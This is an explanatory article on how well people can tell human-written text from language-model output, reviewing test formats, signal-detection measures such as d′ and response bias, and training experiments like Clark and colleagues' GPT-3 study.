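# Training people to distinguish human-written from machine-generated text

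## How is the ability to recognise machine-generated text measured?

Machine-generated text is text that a language model produces, usually by continuing a prompt or answering a request. Since 2019, researchers have tested whether people can tell it from human writing and whether teaching helps. They study this partly because readers who cannot spot machine-generated news or product reviews are easier to mislead with them, and partly because developers have long treated human judgement as the standard for the quality of generated text. Clark, August and colleagues (2021) asked in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* whether ordinary readers could still provide that standard.

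The people who judge the texts are called evaluators. In the early experiments, they were mostly students or crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks through online marketplaces such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. A result such as "70% correct" means little unless the reader knows what the evaluators read, which answers they could give, and what they would have scored by guessing.

### The models behind the texts

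The difficulty of a recognition test depends on both the language model and how words are drawn from it. The model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and a program writes by repeatedly drawing a word according to those probabilities and adding it to the text. The many unlikely words have a substantial combined probability, so an unrestricted draw occasionally produces something odd or contradictory, which readers notice. Programs therefore often draw only from the likelier words. Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues (2019), in *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled*, found that restricting the draw to the 40 most likely words made the text harder for people to recognise but easier for software, which detects the surplus of common words.

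Most of the early experiments used GPT-2 or GPT-3, both from OpenAI. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) introduced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) trained on 8 million web pages to predict the next word. Given an opening, GPT-2 continued in the same style, though it tended to repeat itself and change topic abruptly, and it sometimes described fires burning under water. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPT-3, which was also trained to predict the next word but had 175 billion parameters. It still contradicted itself at times and could lose coherence over a long passage.

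Neither model was trained to follow users' instructions. To get a story, Clark and colleagues gave the model three human-written stories followed by the words "Once upon a time" and had it continue the text.

Later chat models start from the same kind of next-word predictor and then go through further training. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe how OpenAI trained GPT-3 this way in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Hired contractors wrote model answers to a range of requests, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to the same request, and a second model learned from the rankings to predict which answer people would prefer. Finally, OpenAI adjusted the first model to produce answers that the second one scored highly.

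Instruction training also changes the style of the text. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025), the model closest to human English overall was a version of Llama without instruction training, while some texts from an instruction-trained GPT-3.5 had nearly identical stylistic values. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) also attributes some stylistic habits to instruction training, and cites earlier work in which the untuned Llama was much closer to human writing. Teaching people to spot the blunders in GPT-2's text may therefore not help them recognise a chat model's text, which may be identifiable by its uniform style instead.

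### Task formats

In the most common test, evaluators read a single text and judge whether a human or a machine wrote it. Clark and colleagues gave each evaluator five passages and four answer options, from "definitely human-written" to "definitely machine-generated", then combined the "possibly" and "definitely" answers for each source. Guessing gives 50% correct when there are equal numbers of both kinds of text, but an evaluator can beat 50% on an unequal set by always choosing the more common kind.

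Details of the test format affect the score. Ippolito and colleagues showed people an excerpt of 16 tokens (words or pieces of words), asked for a judgement, then doubled the length and asked again, up to 192 tokens, to see how accuracy grew as people read more. Brown and colleagues let people answer "I don't know" and excluded those answers, so their accuracy figure is the share of the remaining answers that were correct.

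In a paired choice, the evaluator sees one human-written and one machine-generated text and says which is which. Clark and colleagues used this format in one of their training methods, with both texts continuing the same opening. Guessing again gives 50% accuracy on average, but the task is easier because the evaluator can compare the two texts directly and knows that exactly one is machine-generated.

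The boundary task mixes human and machine writing in one passage. *RoFT* (Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues, 2020) introduced it as an online game. A ten-sentence passage opens with human writing, and the evaluator reveals it one sentence at a time and tries to stop at the first machine-written sentence. *Real or Fake Text?* (Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues, 2022), a larger follow-up study, puts the rate of exact hits expected from random guessing at 10%. Counting only exact hits is harsh, because someone who stops one sentence late has still recognised machine-generated text, so the game gives partial credit for late guesses.

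### Accuracy and the two kinds of error

Accuracy is the share of all answers that are correct. It counts correct answers on machine-generated and human-written texts together, so researchers also report other rates. The hit rate, which computer scientists call recall, is the share of machine-generated texts that the evaluator calls machine-generated. The false-alarm rate is the share of human-written texts that the evaluator wrongly calls machine-generated. Precision is the share of texts the evaluator called machine-generated that actually were.

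Suppose two evaluators each read the same 100 texts, 50 of each kind.

| | Evaluator A | Evaluator B |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-generated texts called "machine" | 20 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| Human-written texts called "machine" | 10 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| Correct answers | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 60% |
| Hit rate | 40% | 80% |
| False-alarm rate | 20% | 60% |
| Precision | 67% | 57% |

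A answers "human" 70 times and B answers "machine" 70 times. This tendency to favour one answer regardless of the text is called response bias. B's hit rate is twice A's, but A's precision is higher, so which of them looks better depends on the measure. The difference may matter a great deal in practice, since a teacher who judged like B would accuse 30 of 50 honest students.

Researchers also measure agreement, or how far evaluators give the same answers. Krippendorff's α compares the evaluators' disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance; 0 is chance level and 1 is full agreement. Agreement doesn't prove skill, because evaluators who all take spelling mistakes for a sign of a machine will agree and may all be wrong. Values of α from different task formats also aren't directly comparable. In the boundary task, Dugan and colleagues counted two players as agreeing if both stopped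 anywhere at or after the true boundary, or if both judged the whole passage human-written, which is a looser test than requiring them to choose the same sentence.

### Sensitivity

Psychologists separate skill from bias using signal detection theory, which they first applied to perception. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) describes each item as leaving the observer with an impression of some strength, which here would be how machine-like a text seems. Machine-generated texts seem more machine-like on average than human-written ones, but the two ranges overlap. The evaluator sets a threshold and answers "machine" to everything above it. Lowering the threshold raises both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. Getting more hits with fewer false alarms requires a smaller overlap.

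Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z gives the point on the standard bell curve that has a given proportion of the area under the curve to its left. The point is measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. The same change in proportion changes z more near 0% or 100% than near 50%. Moving from 50% to 59% adds 0.23, while moving from 90% to 99% adds slightly more than 1.

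The formula gives −0.25 − (−0.84) = 0.59 for A and 0.84 − 0.25 = 0.59 for B. They are equally good at telling the texts apart but set their thresholds in different places. The usual measure of bias, c, is the average of the two z values with its sign reversed. It is +0.55 for A, who leans towards "human", and −0.55 for B.

Equal accuracy does not always mean equal sensitivity. A third evaluator with a hit rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 40% would also score 60% correct, but with a d′ of only 0.51. Bias lowers accuracy without lowering sensitivity, so accuracy understates the sensitivity of anyone who strongly favours one answer. *Sensitivity and Bias*, a University of Birmingham course handout by Georgeson, gives a more extreme invented example. Doctors who correctly judge 80% of X-ray plates with tumours and 80% of those without have a d′ of 1.68. A machine that is right on 98% of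 the plates with tumours and 62% of those without has the same average accuracy but a d′ of 2.36.

In an experiment on training, a lesson may only make people more suspicious, which raises both their hit rate and their false-alarm rate without making them better at telling the two kinds of text apart. Accuracy is a better guide than the hit rate, but it can also change without any learning. If A stopped favouring "human" but gained no sensitivity, A's accuracy would rise from 60% to just under 62%.

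A d′ of zero means that the evaluator cannot separate the two kinds of text. Negative values can occur by chance in a small sample, but Brown and colleagues noted that accuracy may also fall below 50% if a model's articles consistently impress readers more than human ones. These readers can perceive a difference but label the texts wrongly.

### Comparing scores between formats

If an evaluator is unbiased, d′ can be calculated from accuracy alone, but the formula depends on the task. With single texts, an unbiased evaluator's threshold lies midway between the two averages, half of d′ from each, so d′ = 2·z(accuracy). In a paired choice, the evaluator needs no threshold and picks the text that seems more machine-like. The difference between the two impressions averages d′, and its standard deviation is √2 times that of a single impression, so d′ = √2·z(accuracy).

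An accuracy of 70% therefore corresponds to a d′ of 1.05 with single texts but only 0.74 with pairs. A person who scores 70% on single texts should score about 77% on pairs without having learned anything. Researchers who trained people on single texts and tested them on pairs could mistake that difference for progress. Georgeson warns that a task with two possible answers is not a paired choice if it presents only one item at a time. Bias can affect answers to "Human or machine?" about a single text, and the formula for single texts applies. Neither formula fits the boundary task.

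Many papers report accuracy and the hit rate but not the false-alarm rate. If a test uses equal numbers of human-written and machine-generated texts, the false-alarm rate equals 1 plus the hit rate minus twice the accuracy. For example, Clark and colleagues' untrained evaluators classified 62% of the texts correctly when the machine-generated ones were GPT-2 stories, with a hit rate of 56%. That implies a false-alarm rate of about 32% and a d′ of about 0.6.

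Such figures are approximate because they come from the pooled answers of many people. Pooling is often unavoidable, because an evaluator who reads five texts can easily catch every machine-generated one or none of them, and z is infinite at 100% and at 0%. Hautus (1997) ran simulations in *Calculating Estimates of Sensitivity from Group Data* and found that pooling was less biased than averaging individual values when each person gave few answers, and more biased when each gave many. Stanislaw and Todorov advise pooling only people with similar sensitivity and similar bias. Pooling the two evaluators in the table, for example, gives a hit rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 40%, and so a d′ of 0.51, which is lower than either has alone.

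The formula also assumes that both sets of impressions follow bell curves of equal width. Researchers can test this with graded answers, but not with plain "human" or "machine" answers, because each cut along a graded scale gives another pair of rates. The four-point scale in Clark and colleagues' experiment would give three such pairs.

### Training and aids

Evaluators may do better because they have learned something or because an on-screen aid is helping them. The effect of training should last after the aid is removed, but the benefit of the aid itself may not. To show that training has worked, an experimenter has to test people on new texts without the aid and compare their scores with their own earlier scores or with those of people who had no training.

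Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush (2019) built GLTR (Giant Language model Test Room), the best-known aid from the GPT-2 period, to colour each word of a text by how predictable it is. At each point, a language model ranks all the words that could have come next. The tool marks the actual word green if it ranked in the top 10, yellow if in the top 100, red if in the top 1,000, and purple otherwise. Programs that favour likely words produce mostly green and yellow text, whereas people use unexpected words more often, so their text has more red and purple.

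Gehrmann and colleagues tested 35 students with GLTR, a tool that colours each word in a text according to its rank in a language model's predictions. The students judged five texts without the colours and then, after a brief tutorial, five with them. Their accuracy rose from 54.2% to 72.3%, but three of the five texts in each round were machine-generated, so a student who called every text fake would have scored 60%. The study did not retest the students without the colours, so it does not show whether their unaided accuracy improved.

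The rise therefore measures the students and the tool together. Gehrmann and colleagues hoped that the colours would teach people what to look for, and the tool did prompt the students to think about the texts. One machine-generated passage, for example, kept repeating the name Pérez where a person would have written "he". A reader who had learned to notice such repetition could spot it without the colours, but only an unaided test would show whether the students had learned this.

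## How well do people do without training?

Before trying any lessons, Clark and colleagues tested 780 crowdworkers in the United States. Each person read five passages of a single kind (stories, local news articles or recipes) and rated them on the four-point scale. People had written some of the passages, and one model, either GPT-2 or GPT-3, had written the rest. Each of the six combinations of model and kind of text had 130 evaluators, for a total of 3,900 judgements across the study.

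The researchers cut each passage after the sentence that brought it past 100 words. The human-written stories came from Reddit and were unfiltered for quality. For news, the researchers gave the model a real headline and opening sentence, and for recipes they gave it a title and a list of ingredients. The recipe prompts left the model little freedom, compared with almost complete freedom in the stories.

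### Results for GPT-2 and GPT-3

Evaluators asked to tell GPT-2's texts from human ones were right 57.9% of the time. Those given GPT-3's texts were right 49.9% of the time, no better than guessing. The false-alarm rates below are calculated from accuracy and hit rate, so they are approximate.

| Model and text | Accuracy | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | "Human" answers | Agreement (α) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
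| GPT-2, stories | 62% | 56% | 32% | 55% | 0.10 |
| GPT-2, news | 57% | 47% | 33% | 60% | 0.09 |
| GPT-2, recipes | 55% | 40% | 30% | 65% | 0.03 |
| GPT-3, stories | 48% | 36% | 40% | 62% | 0.03 |
| GPT-3, news | 51% | 37% | 35% | 66% | 0.05 |
| GPT-3, recipes | 50% | 34% | 34% | 66% | 0.00 |

Accuracy fell most for stories, from 62% to 48%. For all three kinds of text, most of the drop came from evaluators mistaking more machine-generated passages for human-written ones. With GPT-3, d′ was within about 0.1 of zero throughout, and agreement between evaluators was also close to zero. Yet evaluators were about as confident as before, and roughly half of all their answers were "definitely" human or "definitely" machine regardless of the model.

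Scores like these could mean that crowdworkers were just clicking through the task. Clark and colleagues tried to exclude such people. They rejected 445 participants (18.6%) across this experiment and the training experiment that followed, for instance because their explanations were vague, copied from the task or inconsistent with their answers. Those who remained did beat chance on GPT-2's stories and news. Still, they had little reason to read closely, since they were paid a flat $1.25, and they saw only five short passages, which left little time to get used to the task.

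### The leaning towards "human"

Half of the texts in the GPT-3 tests were human-written, but evaluators labeled only about 36% of the texts as machine-generated. The rate was about the same for both kinds of text, so they missed about 64% of the machine-generated texts and mislabeled about 36% of the human-written ones.

This leaning did not cause the chance-level accuracy. With the same leaning, people as sensitive as those who read GPT-2's stories (a d′ of about 0.6) would still have been right about 61% of the time. The leaning did determine the kind of mistake people made, so anyone who relies on readers to catch machine-generated news or reviews should expect most of it to get through.

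Clark and colleagues attribute the leaning toward answering "human" to low expectations of language models. In a sample of 150 comments, many came from people who thought a machine could not write casually, describe emotions or even produce correct grammar. One evaluator wrote, "I don't think AIs are capable of writing recipes on their own just yet." Someone who believes this will attribute any competent recipe to a person. This explanation is plausible, but the comments don't establish how much of the leaning it accounts for. The instructions did not give the proportion of machine-generated texts, so some evaluators may have expected most of the five texts to be human-written.

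### News articles and online profiles

Brown and colleagues had obtained a similar figure a year earlier. They had models of eight sizes write articles of about 200 words from the titles and subtitles of 25 articles on the news site newser.com. About 80 people in the United States took a quiz for each model. Half of the articles in each quiz were real, and the human and machine versions of an article appeared in different quizzes. For the full GPT-3, accuracy was 52% (95% confidence interval 49% to 54%).

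People's accuracy tended to fall as the models grew, from 76% for the smallest, with 125 million parameters, to 55% for one with 13 billion. For the model closest in size to GPT-2, accuracy was 62%, not far from the 57% that Clark and colleagues found for shorter news passages from GPT-2.

Brown and colleagues also checked whether participants were making an effort. They gave one group articles from a deliberately bad model, which had no example articles to work from and chose words more randomly. That group was 86% accurate, so participants recruited in the same way could spot poor machine text and were willing to try. Participants spent longer on articles from larger models but still did worse on them. Some of GPT-3's articles were very convincing, and only 12% of answers were correct for one about a split in the United Methodist Church.

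Ippolito and colleagues had found that people do better with more text, so Brown and colleagues repeated the test with articles of about 500 words. Accuracy was again 52%, compared with 88% for articles from the bad model. Each quiz had only 12 articles, the confidence interval ran up to 57%, and the articles came from a different source. There was no sign that the extra length helped, but a test this small would have missed a modest benefit.

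Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022), in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, tested whether people could tell short human-written self-descriptions from machine-generated ones. They collected tens of thousands of online profiles from Airbnb hosts, the dating site OkCupid and the freelance marketplace Guru, and trained models further on each set. They used a GPT-2 with 774 million parameters for the Airbnb profiles and a GPT-3 with 13 billion for the other two. Both were smaller than the models in Clark and colleagues' experiment, but they had been trained further on the kind of text they had to imitate. In the three main experiments, 4,000 people each judged 12 or 16 profiles, half of them machine-generated. Accuracy was between 50% and 52%.

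To test whether an incentive would help, Jakesch and colleagues then offered half of the people who judged dating profiles a $3 bonus, about twice the basic fee, for getting at least 9 of 12 right. This group scored 51.6%, no better than the group without a bonus. The flat fee is therefore less likely to explain Clark and colleagues' result, though a bonus cannot help people who don't know what to look for.

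After each rating, the researchers also told half of the people judging freelancers' profiles whether they had been right. This group scored 51.2%, again no different from the rest. The experiment was a weak test of feedback, because it used 12 profiles of at most 90 words and didn't explain the answers. *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, a 2025 randomised trial of feedback, reached a more hopeful conclusion with texts from the newer GPT-4o.

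The leaning towards "human" was weaker for the profiles, at 53.8% of answers. This figure understates the leaning because Jakesch and colleagues counted "not sure" as a suspicious answer. They compared the leaning to a finding in research on lying that people believe what others tell them unless something makes them suspicious.

### Readers of newer models

GPT-3 is now several models out of date, and later studies have used chat models. Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues (2026), in *TURING*, ran one of the better-balanced tests. They used 500 texts in ten genres, half human-written and half machine-generated, and analysed 7,943 judgements from 214 people. Accuracy was about 59%, which for an unbiased evaluator means a d′ of just under 0.5. Participants slightly favoured answering "human", and practice barely improved their accuracy.

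Two automatic detectors reached 88% on the same material, so the texts differed in ways that most readers did not use. The differences can be large even between models. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 identified the right laboratory for 971 of 973 texts.

*Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, April 2026) reported a more pessimistic result. The study collected 2,318 judgements of news fragments from 1,054 people, who rated each fragment's source on a scale from "certainly machine" to "certainly human". The ratings for human and machine texts did not differ significantly, and no model stood out as easier to recognise. The six models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 2, Gemma and Mistral, all from 2024 or earlier.

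The design can't support a conclusion as firm as the paper's "they cannot". About 98% of the fragments were machine-generated. If participants saw them in that proportion, only about 46 of the judgements concerned human writing. With so few, the study would have had roughly an even chance of missing a real ability equivalent to 56% accuracy on a balanced test. The reported numbers are also inconsistent, since 1,054 people judging the stated minimum of five fragments each would have made at least 5,270 judgements.

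Loth and colleagues found that accuracy rose over the first 15 to 20 fragments and declined after about 30. They attributed the rise to learning and the decline to fatigue. But when almost all the text is machine-generated, people will identify more sources correctly if they become more suspicious, so the early rise may involve no learning. The decline is based on a minority of participants, since three quarters judged 22 fragments or fewer.

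In August the same researchers published *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), a study of disinformation with 504 participants and 2,438 judgements. It used the same online platform and archived dataset, so it is not independent confirmation. The models were the same six plus Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, also from 2024. Participants recognised 58.4% of the machine-generated fragments, but this hit rate can't show that they had any skill without the matching false-alarm rate, which is the share of human-written fragments they judged to be machine-generated. They recognised 58.6% of the false machine-generated stories and only 44.6% of the true ones, perhaps because they took doubtful claims as a sign of machine-generated text.

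Fatigue also looks different in the August analysis. Participants' accuracy at spotting fake news fell from 71.2% over their first ten fragments to 60.9% over fragments 21 to 30, while their accuracy at spotting machine-generated text stayed at about 56%. Fatigue may make people worse at judging whether a story is true, but not at judging who wrote it. The researchers treat this as exploratory because they did not account for differences between participants or for people dropping out.

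*Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026. Of 24 results on text, only two were clearly above chance. That count is too low because Ramos calculated the margin of error from the number of evaluators and ignored how many texts each had judged. For example, two evaluators who identified 97% and 99% of machine-generated application statements did not count as clearly better than chance. Still, most of the results were close to 50%, including many from doctors and university teachers judging texts from their own fields.

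One of the two clear successes came from a study in which 21 women chatted with either a person or a machine. Their accuracy was 85% when they were warned that their partner might be a chatbot and 52% without the warning. The sample is tiny, but almost every other experiment described here also gave such a warning, which everyday readers seldom get. *People remain blissfully ignorant of AI use in everyday messages* (Dolan, 2026) describes research by Jiaqi Zhu and Andras Molnar in which people who knew nothing about how a message was produced assumed a person had written it.

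People who know that a text may be machine-generated do not always lean towards answering "human". In *Confidence without consensus?*, a study of research abstracts from October 2026, urologists were right 49.3% of the time and did better on the human-written abstracts. The paper cites a nearly identical study of ear, nose and throat specialists, who were right 44.7% of the time and more often mistook human abstracts for machine-generated ones. Training that makes people more suspicious would counter the urologists' bias but worsen the other group's.

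A few groups do far better than any of these averages. The 19 evaluators in *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2026) averaged 87.6% across nine languages. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer found that the majority vote of five frequent users of language models was wrong on only one of 300 articles.

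## Do a few minutes of instructions, examples or comparisons help?

Many of the evaluators who did no better than guessing on GPT-3's texts had low expectations of language models, which a short lesson might correct. Clark and colleagues therefore repeated the GPT-3 test with 1,170 new crowdworkers, each of whom first received one of three brief trainings. They wanted trainings that researchers could add to an ordinary crowdworking task without making it long or expensive.

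The trained evaluators read the same stories, news articles and recipes as the untrained ones, so easier material cannot explain any difference between their scores. Both groups used the same four-point scale, and nobody took part in both experiments. Each of the nine combinations of training method and text type had 130 evaluators, who judged five texts each, for 5,850 judgements in total.

### What the evaluators saw

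The researchers gave all evaluators, trained or not, the same short introduction. It explained that the researchers had cut the texts to length, so they might end abruptly, and that evaluators should ignore the human-written words in bold at the start of each text. After each rating, evaluators who had chosen "definitely human-written" explained why, and the others described what they would change to make the text more human-like.

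The instructions group then read further advice from Clark and colleagues, who recommended looking for repetition and for statements that were inaccurate or contradicted each other. They warned against relying on grammar and spelling mistakes, because people make them too, or on a fitting style, because language models imitate style well.

This advice came partly from earlier research and partly from a pilot study in which 22 crowdworkers and 11 graduate students in language technology judged stories by people, GPT-2 and GPT-3. The most accurate participants focused on features such as repetition and were less likely to mention style. The crowdworkers mentioned grammar and spelling far more often than the students did. The advice was the same for all three kinds of text. Clark and colleagues noted that it was the easiest training to ignore, because evaluators did not have to do anything with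 it.

The examples group did three practice rounds with the kind of text they were about to judge. In each round, they read a text, rated it on the usual scale, and then saw the correct answer with a short explanation. One practice story, by GPT-3, was about a man "in a place that was not a place at all" who sits, thinks, and tries to speak and move. The sentence "There was just him and the silence" appears twice. The explanation was that the story was repetitive and didn't seem to progress.

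The comparison group saw the same three texts, each beside a text from the other source with the same prompt, and had to pick the machine-generated one. The story about the man in the silence, for instance, was paired with a person's sarcastic retelling of Little Red Riding Hood, in which the narrator calls the girl's mother an idiot. Evaluators then got the correct answer and the same explanation as the examples group. After this practice, they took the test by judging single texts, like everyone else.

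Clark and colleagues paid $1.25 for both the untrained task and the one with instructions, $1.75 for the one with examples and $2.25 for the one with comparisons. They based the pay on an estimated rate of $10 an hour, so the practice should have taken about three minutes with examples and six with comparisons.

They had planned a fourth training, in which evaluators would rewrite machine-generated text to make it more human-like. Fewer than 30% of participants stayed with the task, and the researchers rejected more than half of the submissions. They dropped the idea, concluding that Mechanical Turk was a poor place for this kind of work, at least in that format and at that price. The experiment therefore covers only trainings that crowdworkers would complete for a dollar or two.

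### Accuracy after training

The table gives the share of correct answers for each group. The last column is the share of answers that were "definitely" human or "definitely" machine, averaged over the three kinds of text.

| Training | All texts | Stories | News | Recipes | "Definitely" answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 48% | 51% | 50% | 50% |
| Instructions | 52% | 50% | 56% | 50% | 49% |
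| Examples | 55% | 57% | 53% | 56% | 65% |
| Comparison | 53% | 56% | 52% | 51% | 53% |

All three groups scored higher than the untrained evaluators, but only the examples group did so by a statistically significant margin. Its average score was higher by a quarter of the standard deviation between individuals (Cohen's d = 0.25, which compares groups of people and is not the same as d′). Evaluators in the examples group averaged about 2.8 correct answers out of five, compared with 2.5 for untrained evaluators. A rough calculation from the published figures gives a 95% confidence interval of 2 to 9 percentage points for the gain. Even at the top of that range, trained evaluators would get about two texts in five wrong.

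The gain from examples was 8.6 points for stories, 6.2 for recipes and 1.9 for news. Clark and colleagues suggest that the examples may have corrected a belief that machines cannot write anything creative, which would matter most for stories. But about two of the 8.6 points arose because the untrained story group scored slightly below 50%, probably by chance.

None of these three gains was statistically significant on its own, and Clark and colleagues report in the abstract that accuracy "did not significantly improve across the three domains". This is weaker evidence against the training than it may sound. To guard against chance findings among many comparisons, they required a p-value below 0.0033 (the usual 0.05 divided by 15). With 130 people in each group, the true gain had to be about 11 points for a test this strict to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The gain for stories would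 probably have passed the usual threshold if it had been the only comparison. The results are compatible with a modest benefit for all three kinds of text, and also with no benefit for news.

The experiment is also too small to rank the trainings. The examples group beat the comparison group by about two points, with a margin of error of about three, so the two methods may work equally well. The instructions group had the highest score for news, at 56%. Advice about inaccurate and contradictory statements may be especially useful for news, but each group's score on each kind of text has a margin of error of about four points, and one high score among nine could easily be luck.

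Agreement between evaluators was low. The highest α, 0.11, was among people who read the instructions and then judged stories, and they were right only 50% of the time. The instructions may have led them to apply similar rules without making those rules more accurate.

Examples made people more confident as well as more accurate. The share of "definitely" answers rose from about 50% to 65%, while accuracy rose by only five or six points. Clark and colleagues don't report how often the "definitely" answers were correct, so we can't tell whether calibration got worse. But a short lesson that ends with the right answers could easily leave people feeling more expert than they are, and a teacher or editor who acted on that feeling would accuse more people while being only slightly better at judging texts.

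### Better judgement or more suspicion?

A rise in accuracy from 50% to 55% could mean that evaluators correctly identified more machine-generated texts, more human-written ones, or both. Clark and colleagues report each group's hit rate and share of "human" answers, which are enough to calculate its false-alarm rate. If half of the texts are machine-generated, the share of "machine" answers is the average of the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. Untrained evaluators answered "machine" for 37.85% of the stories and had a hit rate of 36%, so their false-alarm rate was about 2 × 37.85 − 36, or 40%.

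The false-alarm rates and d′ values below are reconstructions of this kind and do not appear in the paper. Calculating the false-alarm rate from accuracy instead gives nearly the same results, except for untrained evaluators reading news, where one method gives 32% and the other 35%. Rounding can't explain that gap, so the table omits this group.

| Text and training | Hit rate | False-alarm rate (reconstructed) | d′ (reconstructed) |
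|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, none | 36% | 40% | −0.1 |
| Stories, instructions | 42% | 43% | 0.0 |
| Stories, examples | 53% | 40% | 0.3 |
| Stories, comparison | 57% | 46% | 0.3 |
| News, instructions | 43% | 31% | 0.3 |
| News, examples | 45% | 39% | 0.2 |
| News, comparison | 48% | 44% | 0.1 |
| Recipes, none | 34% | 34% | 0.0 |
| Recipes, instructions | 33% | 32% | 0.0 |
| Recipes, examples | 51% | 39% | 0.3 |
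| Recipes, comparison | 46% | 45% | 0.0 |

With examples, evaluators caught 53% of GPT-3's stories instead of 36%, and they mistook human-written stories for machine-generated ones about as often as before. Their sensitivity rose about halfway to the d′ of 0.6 that untrained evaluators had achieved on GPT-2's stories. They still misjudged four in ten human-written stories, so a trained evaluator's judgment that a story is machine-generated would be weak evidence.

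Comparisons had a very different effect on recipes. The hit rate rose from 34% to 46%, but the false-alarm rate rose from 34% to 45%. These evaluators became more suspicious of all recipes, but no better at telling human-written ones from machine-generated ones. For stories, the comparison group had many more hits and somewhat more false alarms, so it became both better at telling the two apart and more suspicious overall.

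The extra suspicion may come from the practice format. Every practice pair contained exactly one machine-generated text, which could have taught people to expect half of what they read to be machine-generated. That expectation would make their answers more evenly split, and evaluators did answer "human" about 65% of the time without training, 56% after examples and 52% after comparisons. Clark and colleagues did not test this explanation.

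Each rate in the table is based on roughly 325 answers and has a margin of error of at least five points. The large changes, such as the 17-point rise in hits for stories and for recipes after examples, are well outside that margin. The rise in false alarms for recipes after examples is only five points, so it is weak evidence of a real increase.

Clark and colleagues note that examples and comparisons produced the highest hit rates and F1 scores. F1 is an average of precision and the hit rate, pulled towards the lower of the two, and it can rise when only bias has changed. On an evenly split set, a person who calls every text machine-generated has a precision of 50% and a hit rate of 100%, which gives an F1 of 0.67, higher than any group in the experiment achieved. For recipes, the comparison group's F1 rose from 0.41 to 0.49 with almost no change in sensitivity. Clark and colleagues cautiously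 interpret the higher scores as a sign that evaluators had become willing to call a wider range of texts machine-generated, and the reconstructed rates support that reading.

### The comparison with untrained evaluators

The trained evaluators judged new texts without any on-screen help, which was a strength of the design. However, the untrained evaluators they were compared with came from the earlier experiment, so the two groups may have differed in ways unrelated to training. It is safer to recruit everyone together and assign them to the conditions at random, as Milička, Marklová and colleagues did in *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits* (2025), a study of feedback.

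Crowdworkers recruited at different times can give noticeably different answers. In *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021) had a new group of workers rate the same 200 human-written stories on each of three days, with the same entry requirements and starting time. On a five-point scale, the average rating for relevance to the prompt was 3.71 on each of the first two days and 3.46 on the third. The average rating for how enjoyable the stories were was 3.37, then 3.73, then 3.42. Agreement among workers about grammar was 0.21 on the first day and slightly below zero on the second.

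The largest of these swings was about a third of a standard deviation, larger than the effect of 0.25 that Clark and colleagues found for examples. The two numbers aren't strictly comparable, because one describes individual ratings of quality and the other describes people's scores on a test with right answers. A group that rates more generously has a different bias but may be just as good at telling texts apart. Differences between groups of workers could therefore explain a general rise in suspicion, like the one for recipes after comparisons, more easily than extra hits without extra false alarms.

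Carelessness is a more serious worry, because people who don't read the texts will score about 50% whatever they have learned. Across Karpinska and colleagues' experiments, between 20% and 72% of ratings (42% on average) came from workers who typically spent less than 40 seconds on a task, which is too little time to read a story and judge it on four qualities. If Clark and colleagues' untrained group happened to include more careless people than the group shown examples, training would look effective even if it taught nothing.

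Two results from Clark and colleagues' experiments make this less likely. Workers recruited the same way for the earlier experiment beat chance on GPT-2's output, so enough of them were reading the texts. If the second experiment had simply attracted better workers, the group given instructions should have benefited too, but it scored only two points above the untrained group. Two points is still a sizeable part of the five or six that examples added, so some of that gain may have come from the change of workers.

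The groups also differed in pay, but that probably doesn't explain their results. The examples group earned 50 cents more than the untrained group for the extra reading, which might have attracted more conscientious people. However, the comparison group earned the most and did no better than the examples group. Jakesch and colleagues also found that offering a bonus for correct answers made no difference when people judged dating profiles.

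The effect of rejecting participants is harder to assess, because Clark and colleagues give only a combined rejection rate, 18.6%, for both experiments and not a rate for each group. They rejected people mostly for poor written explanations. The examples group had just read three sample explanations, which might have helped even careless workers write acceptable ones. If so, that group would have kept more of its weaker members, and the experiment would understate the benefit. But the longer task might also have driven careless people away, which would have the opposite effect.

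Each person gave only five answers, too few for the researchers to measure individual skill reliably. An average gain of five points could mean that everyone improved slightly, or that a minority improved a great deal while most people learned nothing. If the second is true, anyone hiring for a job such as moderating reviews could train many candidates and keep the few who did well. The test came straight after the practice, so it doesn't show how long the benefit lasts.

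### Short lessons and small gains

The examples combined several things that might each have helped: reading GPT-3's text, practising with the rating scale, seeing the correct answers and reading the explanations. The experiment can't separate their effects. In Jakesch and colleagues' experiment, feedback without explanations brought no improvement. This might suggest that the explanations are important, but the profiles were short and may have given people less to notice.

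The choice of practice texts could also matter. Clark and colleagues used one set of three for each kind of text. A story that repeats a whole sentence helps people recognize other GPT-3 stories only if many of them have similar faults. Different examples might have changed the order of the results for stories, news and recipes.

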